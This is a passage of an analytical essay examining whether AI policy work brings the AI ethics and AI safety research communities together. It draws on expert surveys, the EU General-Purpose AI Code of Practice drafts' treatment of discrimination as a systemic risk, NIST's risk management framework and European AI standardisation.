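The two camps may work on the same problems even if they ignore each other's papers. In a separate analysis, one of the two researchers coded every paper by the risks and remedies it discusses, using only titles and abstracts. Both literatures describe weak governance and too little coordination between countries as problems. But ethics papers mainly call for governance that establishes who is accountable and who is liable for harm, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems robust and reliable from design through use.

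The two camps approach open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, differently. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety researchers mostly study how people might misuse such models, while ethics researchers connect them with accountability. Some papers that bridge the camps also ask who controls AI and who can afford to use it. Restricting downloads might therefore reduce the misuse that concerns safety researchers while increasing the concentration of power that worries the ethics camp.

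Audits are another area of overlap. Ethics researchers have developed bias tests, "datasheets", which record a dataset's origins, and "model cards", which describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Safety researchers have developed risk assessment frameworks and "safety cases", each a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An auditor could ask a company for all of these, but that would not settle the dispute between the tenants' union and the biosecurity charity over what to test.

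Among the papers that bridge the camps, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discuss the knowledge and legal powers that public oversight needs, compared with 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. Among the 26 confrontational ethics papers, 7 discuss them. So when ethics researchers discuss oversight in a paper that engages with the safety camp, they are more often attacking that camp than looking for common ground. These numbers are small, another language model coded the papers, and nobody checked its coding against an independent reading. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a shared interest in audits will by itself bring researchers together.

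When researchers do cross the divide, they usually discuss what AI should be for and how to govern it. This is more encouraging for the idea that policy work brings the two camps together. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

Both bibliometric studies sample research papers, so they can't measure contact among policy staff. A legislative aide who spends a year negotiating with both camps may never publish anything, and twenty organisations can lobby for a bill together without producing a joint paper. Co-authorship also doesn't show that two people agree on priorities.

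### What people who work on AI policy have told researchers

*Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, is the closest thing to direct evidence. It surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. Governance was the main area of 25 respondents, but only two of the 93 worked in government and three were policy analysts. About 71 per cent were academics, so the survey is better evidence about people who study AI policy than about people who make it.

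In *Studying People to Study AI*, 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area. This doesn't show that the two camps mix, because the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative (mainly philosophy). Someone who moves from testing dangerous models to writing rules for them crosses from technical work into governance but stays in the safety camp. Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across areas than governance researchers did, which fits the idea that policy brings more contact. However, recruitment was mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the camps together, so people who want nothing to do with the other camp probably don't attend.

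The survey also asked respondents to rate four possible harms: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction. They rated biased decisions and extinction as higher risks than the other two, and researchers in different areas did not differ significantly on how serious the risks were. Governance researchers thought it more likely that the harms had already begun, averaging 2.58 on a five-point scale, against 2.02 for technical and 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers. Respondents rated each harm separately, so they could give both bias and extinction the top score without saying which should take priority.

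Some interviewees questioned how much real contact the conference produced. One governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence" there. A sociotechnical researcher thought the attempts to bridge the two camps "didn't quite work this year".

For *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in the US public and non-profit sectors, all before October 2023. They analysed the answers to a question about which AI ethics policies the interviewees knew of. Five named the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and six could not name any specific document. One interviewee described a "big divide" in government, though this was between defence-related agencies and others. Where people work may divide policy staff as much as which camp they come from. Weichert and colleagues also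 asked how the 15 had moved from science into policy. The answers would be useful here, but the published analysis does not cover them.

Two other studies asked experts to compare risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists over two rounds in mid-2024. Each round included five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent of the first-round panel chose concentrated power, 46 per cent disinformation and 41 per cent algorithmic discrimination. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term harm than about extinction. However, a question about democracy is likely to draw answers about power and disinformation, and Ojanen and colleagues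 do not report the policymakers' answers separately.

For the larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. Each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. Only 26.8 per cent chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. With opinion so scattered, even a panel of only policy staff might not divide neatly into two rankings. But the study reports results for the panel as a whole, so the averages could hide two opposed groups.

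These studies provide very little evidence about policy staff, the people the claim is about. None reports which camp the staff came from, how often they work with the other camp, or whether their priorities have changed since they took the job.

### Selection or influence

If a better survey found that the two camps' priorities were much closer among policy staff than among researchers, the reason might be that pragmatic people are more likely to choose policy work, not that the work brought the camps together. Someone who regards the other camp as a dangerous distraction probably won't apply for a job that involves meeting its members every week, and an agency that has to deal with both camps may not hire them.

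The average view in a policy office can also shift because people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people take policy jobs, of whom 40 already think both kinds of harm deserve attention and 60 care about only one. If half of the 60 quit in frustration over three years and everyone else stays, the share who think both deserve attention rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

Policy work could also bring the two camps' priorities closer, because staff who negotiate with the other camp hear its best arguments and meet the people it wants to protect. But they may only learn to sound balanced because the job requires it. If a new AI system or a scandal over biased software frightens everybody, priorities may converge among researchers as well, in which case policy work would not be the cause.

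A single survey, however large, can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they enter policy work, after they enter and again once they leave, and also follow similar people who never entered. Policy fellowships would suit such a study because many have more qualified applicants than places. If a fellowship chose among its finalists by lottery, the winners and losers would start out alike on average, and a later difference in their views would be evidence of the fellowship's influence. Without a lottery, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one.

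The questions would have to force a choice, such as how to divide twenty audits between housing software and the largest language models. Anonymous answers would help show whether people had changed their views or only how they behaved at work. If they had only adapted to the job, their anonymous answers would stay the same, or their old priorities would return after they left it. Researchers would also need to record who worked alongside the other camp, since working only with one's own camp might harden opinions.

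Such a study would need many more people than anyone has yet interviewed. Suppose 30 per cent of unsuccessful applicants would divide the audits fairly evenly, and two years of policy work raised that to 45 per cent. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Some evidence would be easier to gather in the meantime. Saeri and colleagues questioned the same panel three times in three months, showed its members each other's reasons between rounds, and have made the data public. Others could use it to check whether people with opposed priorities moved closer together after reading those reasons, although three months of questionnaires are a poor substitute for years of drafting policy. Co-authorship records could also help. If people in policy jobs had already written with both camps before taking those jobs, that would suggest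 the jobs attract people who work across the divide. It would be more plausible that the work influenced them if they first wrote with the other camp after they started.

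## Drafting rules: the EU code for general-purpose AI models

In 2024 and 2025, about 1,000 people helped write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of rules for the most capable AI models sold in the European Union. The code contains tools that both camps had asked for, such as outside evaluation of models and prompt reports of serious incidents. But its drafters also had to list the risks that every company must assess, and that list was much harder to leave vague than the tools were. Discrimination was on the list in the first two drafts and was removed in the third. The final text of July 2025 awkwardly left it neither fully on the list nor fully off it.

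### A definition with room for both camps

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Extra rules apply to models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), and the European Commission can add others. Companies that provide these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

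Under the act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on a model.

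That definition can be read to cover both camps' concerns. A chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen threatens public health and public security, and biased software threatens fundamental rights, which in EU law include protection from discrimination. The definition doesn't rank these harms, and it leaves open how closely a harm must depend on advanced capabilities to count as "specific" to them. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so a strict reading could exclude discrimination.

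The legislators left the details to a code of practice, which companies could choose to follow to show that they complied with the act. The drafters of the Code then had to decide what the words meant, as others must in Sunstein's account of vague laws.

### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose people with relevant expertise and no financial interests, and tried to balance gender and geography. Four led a working group on transparency and copyright. The other nine led three groups on systemic risk, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute hosts online,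 the nine describe their backgrounds as a mix of industry, academia and policymaking.

Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he also edited the International AI Safety Report, which covers bias, privacy and environmental harm as well, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025). One chair's record is also weak evidence of how nine people ranked the dangers, so it doesn't show that the safety camp controlled the list of risks. The nine presented their drafts jointly, so readers can't tell from the texts who argued for what.

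Most other participants contributed by commenting. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. In the survey on the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), respondents had 500 characters, or about 80 words, to say which risks the drafters should add to the main list, though they could attach longer documents. The AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential.

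Under this system, a discrimination lawyer and a biosecurity researcher could both write to the drafters three times and never see each other's arguments. Working group meetings allowed more contact, but AI companies had separate workshops, and the drafters planned others for civil society groups. A list of 1,000 participants is therefore poor evidence that the camps worked together, since they would also share a venue under the compartmentalized coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

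### Discrimination from draft to draft

The first draft appeared in November 2024. It listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, still objected that the list neglected harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence, in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT 2024). The ethics and safety camps were therefore already arguing about priorities, even though the list included the main concerns of both.

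The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that December, kept discrimination on the main list but narrowed it to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Examples included the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and a biased model that passes its bias on to the many products built with it. Deliberate misuse did not count. A company would have had to define an unacceptable level of discrimination, as it would for weapons or cyberattacks.

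The drafters also published the considerations behind their choices, and different risks score highly on different considerations. A pathogen spreads quickly, does irreversible harm and needs only a few people to release it, so it scores highly on speed, irreversibility and "asymmetric impact". Discrimination scores higher on others, such as whether international frameworks already recognise the risk and whether researchers know how to measure it. Anyone using the considerations would have to decide how much weight to give each, so the argument about priorities would remain.

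On 11 March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination from the main list to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", together with privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and harm to the environment. Four risks remained on the main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. In the third draft, the European Commission's experts explained that they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that some of the risks they had dropped were serious but "better addressed" by other laws.

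| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Main list, in a narrower form |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Second tier |
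| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | An example that companies must draw on when listing possible risks |

Critics called the second tier "optional", including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the four working groups, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom were also working-group members. They cited the drafters' statement that *risk tiers* were now optional for risks outside the main list. But a risk tier is a defined level of danger that a company uses to decide whether a model is acceptable, so the statement was not about whether to assess those risks.

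Under the third draft, a company had to select any other risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities, but the company itself would judge whether a risk met these conditions. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, warned that harms to rights might go unnoticed if companies could choose which risks to assess.

### Two routes to a risk assessment

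The final text gives discrimination more weight than the third draft did, but less than the second. The relevant provisions are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that applies to models with systemic risk. Its Measure 2.1 sets out two ways for a risk to be included in a company's assessment.

A company that makes a model with systemic risk must assess the four risks from the third draft's main list, now called "specified" risks. It can't leave out CBRN on the grounds that nobody would use its model for such weapons. It may conclude that the danger is small, but only if its assessment shows this.

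Every other risk has to pass through a filter:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model might pose, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is among the examples that the company must draw on. It must also consider outside research, past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office.
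2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source, one of ten harmful tendencies that a model may have.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

Discrimination is most likely to drop out at the third step. The Code lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the AI Act, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It also lists six "contributing" characteristics, including that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with the number of people the model reaches.

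The tenant-scoring software in the audit example has a gap of eight percentage points between white and Black applicants. If the company behind the underlying model tested last year's weaker model and found the same gap, it could reasonably conclude that the bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities, and stop there. If ten times as many landlords then adopted the software, the 4,000 extra refusals a year would become 40,000, but the gap would still be the same as in the older model. Greater reach is only a contributing characteristic, so the company could still argue that the risk is not systemic.

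If the older model's gap had been three points, the bias would have grown along with the models' abilities, and the company would need to explain why a risk that increases with capability is not specific to capability. The Code doesn't define "specific", so two honest companies with the same test results could reach different conclusions.

Once a company has identified a risk as systemic, it has nearly the same duties whichever route led to that finding. It must work out scenarios in which the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company may not release the model until it has fixed the problem.

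For the four specified risks, the final Code requires a company to define risk tiers in terms of what the model can do. For any other risk the company identifies, such as discrimination, tiers are the default, but it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They may well be unsuitable for discrimination, since bias is more a tendency than an ability. The third draft was less strict, with tiers compulsory only for the main list.

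A company that rules out discrimination as a risk at the third step must still send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing the model, describing how it identified risks of all five types. This gives civil rights lawyers a written record, which is less than the compulsory assessment that biosecurity researchers get.

### The argument over "specific"

The AI Act's wording gave the drafters a good case. Its definition first requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. It mentions a model's reach later, as one reason why such a risk may have a significant impact. If a harm could qualify through reach alone, the words about high-impact capabilities would have very little effect.

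They also had a practical case, since the company that trains a model often can't know whether a landlord or a bank will use it, or what other data the product will combine with it. One consideration in the second draft was whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess a risk, and some discrimination only becomes visible in the finished product. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that companies use to make decisions about people. The drafters thought these rules, along with EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, were better suited to dealing with discrimination.

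CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a seven-page legal reply from the organisation's European office, disputes both points. It argues that the drafters made companies apply the same kind of test twice. A model has to be highly capable to fall under the extra rules, and then each risk has to be linked to those capabilities as well. CDT would look at the scale of a model's impact instead. When hundreds of products depend on one model, an old problem such as bias can become much larger even if the model has no new abilities.

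CDT also cites other parts of the act. Recital 110, in the act's explanatory introduction, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk and describes such risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. The act counts infringements of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents. It also lets the Commission write its own rules if technical standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, so CDT finds it odd that a code of practice could neglect those rights.

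Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that the legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI, which covers bias and privacy. They also describe a public letter to the Commission in which the AI Act's lead negotiators, including members of the European Parliament, argued that a systemic risk can come from a model's large-scale adoption alone. Civil society groups made the same point in a joint letter.

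Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, and politicians' later accounts of what they meant carry less weight than what they enacted. On the definition alone, the drafters' reading seems a little stronger to a plain reader. But the recital makes it hard to defend a reading so strict that discrimination could never qualify. The final Code does not go that far.

CDT's most useful argument may be one that accepts the drafters' test. It cites research on how AI models respond to African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, at least one kind of discrimination gets worse as models improve. The evidence covers only one dialect, and bias in a language test is not the same as people being refused jobs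 or flats. Still, it is the kind of outside research that the final Code requires companies to take into account.

The drafters' test also doesn't cleanly separate manipulation from discrimination. Older models can do both, yet manipulation stayed on the main list. The final Code describes this risk partly as a significant increase in the ability to persuade and deceive. One could describe discrimination similarly, as a significant increase in the number of decisions a single biased model can influence. The drafters presumably thought capability was more closely connected to persuasion than to discrimination, and they may have been right, but the difference is one of degree.

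As for other laws, CDT argues that each one leaves a gap:

- The AI Act's main rules on fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them. A product can contain a very powerful model and still fall outside the high-risk category. Even a high-risk product's maker only has to manage risks that it can reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate information, and it usually can't retrain somebody else's model.
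- Data protection law may not apply to a model at all if the personal data in it is anonymous, which regulators judge case by case.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no such assessment.

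The first gap matters most for the tenant-scoring software. Its maker might trace bias to the language model but be unable to remove it. The company that trained the model could remove the bias but might not be required to look for it. The drafters' answer also depended on the high-risk rules taking effect on time, and the EU has since delayed them.

### What the dispute reveals about the camps

Critics of the third draft mostly blamed companies, although the draft could be read as a victory for the safety camp, which worries about every risk on the main list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw a process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that a participant at a civil society workshop in March 2025 spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. One remark by an unnamed participant can't show why discrimination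 moved. The drafters also described the third draft as a simplification, and shortening a list means removing something that somebody considers a priority.

Not everyone in business wanted the resulting list either. *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, objected to the four selected risks. The company preferred to focus on more immediate concerns rather than predictions about technology years ahead. On that question it was closer to the civil rights groups than to many AI safety researchers, which fits Bristow and colleagues' point that the debate has more than two camps.

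The Code is bad evidence for the strong claim. CDT's position on priorities was much the same in March 2025 as in late 2024, after two further drafts and much correspondence, and its tone had hardened, if anything. A few months may be too short for anyone to change their mind. Private views could also have moved more, since public submissions exist to press a case, but nothing in the published exchange suggests that they did.

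The quality of the disagreement changed. In 2023 members of the two camps accused each other of distraction and hype. Two years later, CDT and the drafters were arguing about whether "specific" requires a causal link between a harm and an advanced capability, a question evidence can help answer. CDT wanted the code to protect fundamental rights as strongly as it protected against weapons and loss of control, and didn't ask the drafters to take either off the list.

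CDT also praised a tool more familiar from the safety camp. The third draft required companies to define a level of unacceptable risk for each of the four selected dangers and to plan for withholding a model that reached it. CDT called this safeguard "crucial for fundamental rights risks" and complained that it would not apply to those risks. This is good evidence for the weak claim, because a group that puts present harms first saw a use for a tool designed with catastrophes in mind, without making catastrophes its own priority.

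### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Both sides support independent evaluation. The final Code requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company for money or management. That is hard to reconcile with paying them a fee for the evaluation, but the Code does expect companies to procure them. A company can do without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

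After release, companies must also give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with its safeguards reduced. Companies may not take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms would be as valuable to a researcher testing the model for bias as to one testing whether it will help with weapons.

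CDT welcomed external assessment in the third draft but noted that assessors only had to examine the risks a company had already identified, not look for ones it had missed. The final Code gives both camps the external assessment they wanted, but it has the same limit, because it ties each evaluation to an identified systemic risk. The company's list of risks therefore largely determines what assessors examine. If a company decides that discrimination is not systemic, the compulsory evaluation will not cover it.

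Incident reporting depends less on that list. Companies must send the AI Office, and national authorities where relevant, an initial report within a period that varies with the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
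| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, so the deadlines don't rank harms by importance. They seem to reflect how quickly authorities need to act to stop the damage from spreading. Each deadline runs from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Companies must update reports on unresolved incidents every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

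Suppose a tenants' union in Brussels publishes evidence on 1 March that scoring software illegally rejects applicants with foreign names. The company behind the underlying model reads it the same day and suspects its model is responsible. It has until 16 March to report the incident, even if its own risk assessment never mentioned discrimination. When it next lists possible risks, it must take the incident into account. The shared instrument could therefore bring a present harm back into the assessment, although the harm would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

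But discrimination is harder to notice than a power cut. A rejected tenant rarely knows which model was involved, or that other people with similar names were rejected too. Companies must watch news reports, research and incident databases, and tell users and other businesses how to report problems, but they will never hear about many cases.

People inside a company may know more than outsiders. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks. In the final Code, non-retaliation is only one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", though the EU's directive on whistleblowers still applies. The example concerns information about systemic risks, so here too, whether it covers reports of discrimination depends on whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

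### Signatures and enforcement

Signatories of the Code include Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's website collected by AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed the safety and security chapter. The AI Office chairs a joint taskforce of signatories to help them apply the Code consistently. This could in time reduce the differences in how they interpret "specific".

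Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that companies following the Code would have a "presumption of compliance" with the AI Act. Under the final text, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a company had followed the Code's steps and still failed to assess a systemic risk.

According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later, and will gain it for models already on the market in August 2027. By December 2026, it had therefore held its power over new models for four months.

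A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is an early sign of how developers might use the Code. It is written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, and is aimed at "potential catastrophic risks". The four specified risks suit that purpose well. But METR specialises in such risks, and its template doesn't show how any signatory treats discrimination.

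The signatories' Model Reports would be much better evidence. They should show whether a company put discrimination on its initial list, whether it then judged the risk to be systemic, and how much bias it would accept. But companies send the full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a published framework leaves out discrimination, the company may have considered the risk and rejected it, or never considered it, and only the AI Office can find out which.

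## Writing standards and risk frameworks

The EU code had to name the harms that every company must assess, which proved difficult. Management standards mostly avoid this problem because they set out a procedure, such as keeping a list of risks, making someone responsible for each one, running tests and fixing what they reveal. The organisation decides which risks go on the list. A civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher can therefore recommend the same standard, each assuming that sensible users will put the right harms at the top.

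### A procedure without a ranking

The best-known American example is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary, and organisations of any size in any sector can adopt it. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the overview on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

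The framework describes AI risks as "long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localized", which covers the worries of both camps without weighing them against each other. Its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI includes both "safe" and "fair", with harmful biases managed. It doesn't prescribe how much of any risk an organisation should accept.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion document on the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. Its single list of twelve risks includes both information about weapons and harmful bias. The list is alphabetical, so weapons come first only because their entry begins with "CBRN". NIST says the profile proposes actions that suit an organisation's own "goals and priorities", so here too each organisation ranks the risks for itself.

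### Two risks, four functions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results and following up.

Suppose the company behind the language model in the audit example adopts the framework. It is worried that the model makes tenant-scoring software reject Black applicants more often, and also that the model could help someone grow a pathogen. It might do the following:

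| Function | Biased tenant scores | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Name someone who can stop a release, and set the largest acceptable gap in approval rates | Name someone who can stop a release, and set the most help the model may give beyond a search engine |
| Map | Ask landlords how they use the scores and tenants how refusals affect them | Ask biologists which steps are hardest and who might attempt them |
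| Measure | Compare scores for applications that differ only in name or neighbourhood | Compare novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine |
| Manage | Retrain the model, warn software makers, track approval rates | Block some answers, restrict access, watch for suspicious conversations |

The work of managing the two risks overlaps most under "govern". A company that doesn't know who may stop a release will handle both badly, and the same record-keeping rules work for any harm. NIST lists documented roles, staff training and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk, all of which either camp could have proposed.

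The tests have much less in common. The company would need about 550 test applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the eight-point gap from the audit example. It can't test the risk of an attack in the same way. It would need about 3 million years without an attack to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one was below one in a million, so it has to rely on expert judgement about how help in a laboratory turns into attacks.

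The need to rank harms comes up again under "manage". If engineers have time to fix only one problem before launch, the framework gives the company a way to make and record the choice but doesn't determine which problem to fix. Two companies could follow it faithfully and choose differently. Support from both camps for such a framework is therefore good evidence that they back the same tool, but it reveals almost nothing about which harms they put first.

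### Editing the framework

In a notice above the framework's text, NIST says the White House instructed it, in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change. All three matter more to the ethics camp than to the safety camp, and the notice mentions no cuts to passages on security or dangerous capabilities.

The effect depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction, which doesn't name bias or discrimination. A broad edit might remove "fair" from the characteristics of trustworthy AI, while a narrow one would leave it in, and companies could keep testing for bias as before. The instruction also names the framework but not the Generative AI Profile, even though the profile's list of risks includes environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers disinformation.

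The most obvious target is a category called Govern 3, in which NIST asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce when they map, measure and manage risks. Staffing matters because the framework leaves the choice of harms to its users, so the people who do the mapping largely determine what the company tests. A team whose members have never had trouble renting a flat may not think of testing rental software. Deleting Govern 3 could make bias less likely to be among the harms a company tests for, even if the framework kept all its text on bias testing.

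At the launch in January 2023, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said the framework should advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all", according to NIST. Two and a half years later, a new administration wanted the references to equity removed. Stix and Maas had warned that agreements of this kind can be brittle if a new question divides the parties. This one was vulnerable even without such a division, because the text belonged to a government agency and the president's staff could order changes whatever the 240 organisations had agreed.

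NIST says the revision is in progress, and its website still displays the 2023 summary, which warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". Its newer work leans towards security. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A month later, prompted by the Action Plan, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A biased decision could count as a malfunction, so the report leaves room for ethics concerns. But the planned follow-up starts with guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and with preparing model developers, which would do little for a tenant rejected by such a decision.

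The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". Dickey reports in *AI by any other name* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", though the order did not change existing legal definitions. The safety camp's founding thinkers used the word for a machine far more intelligent than any human. US agencies now also use it for software that sorts rental applications, so the two camps may share another word that has two meanings.

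The ethics camp has more reason than the safety camp to resist the edits. Without Govern 3, a tenants' union would lose one of the few parts of the framework it can use, while a biosecurity charity would still have everything it needs for testing pathogen risks. If safety organisations spent their own lobbying time defending Govern 3, that would be strong evidence that joint work on standards had changed their priorities, because the provision mainly helps the ethics camp.

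### How a European standard gets legal force

European standards have more legal weight than NIST's framework. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and check their data, but it gives little technical detail. Since 1985 EU legislators have often written only the essential requirements and left the detail to private standards organisations. Two of these, CEN and CENELEC, bring together national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

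A standard normally goes through five stages, which the European Commission partly describes in a reply to the European Ombudsman:

1. The Commission asks for the standard. It made its first request on AI in 2023 and amended it in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.
2. Experts in the committee's working groups write a draft. Commission officials attend and advise but can't vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and collect comments. People in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to their national body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, explains.
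4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the result against the act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

In October 2025, with the work running late, CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an equality lawyer pointed out a weak bias test during the enquiry, companies could still use the test until that version appeared.

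The law firm CMS reports that the accelerated drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that critics objected to the smaller group of drafters. The ethics camp's main subjects therefore went through the less open procedure. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. They may not have used them every time, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote on the quality management standard closed in June 2026.

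By then the committee had published 18 standards and had 35 in development, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The quality management standard is among those published. The risk management standard, which bears more directly on the harms a company looks for, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, according to the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

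### Who can afford to take part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of committee members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they worked on JTC 21. It found 143:

| Type of organisation | People | Share |
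|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work, so a search of LinkedIn may overstate their share. But the Commission itself told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry makes up the majority, arguing that technical standards need industry's knowledge. It added that civil society clearly has more experts here than in standards for other safety laws.

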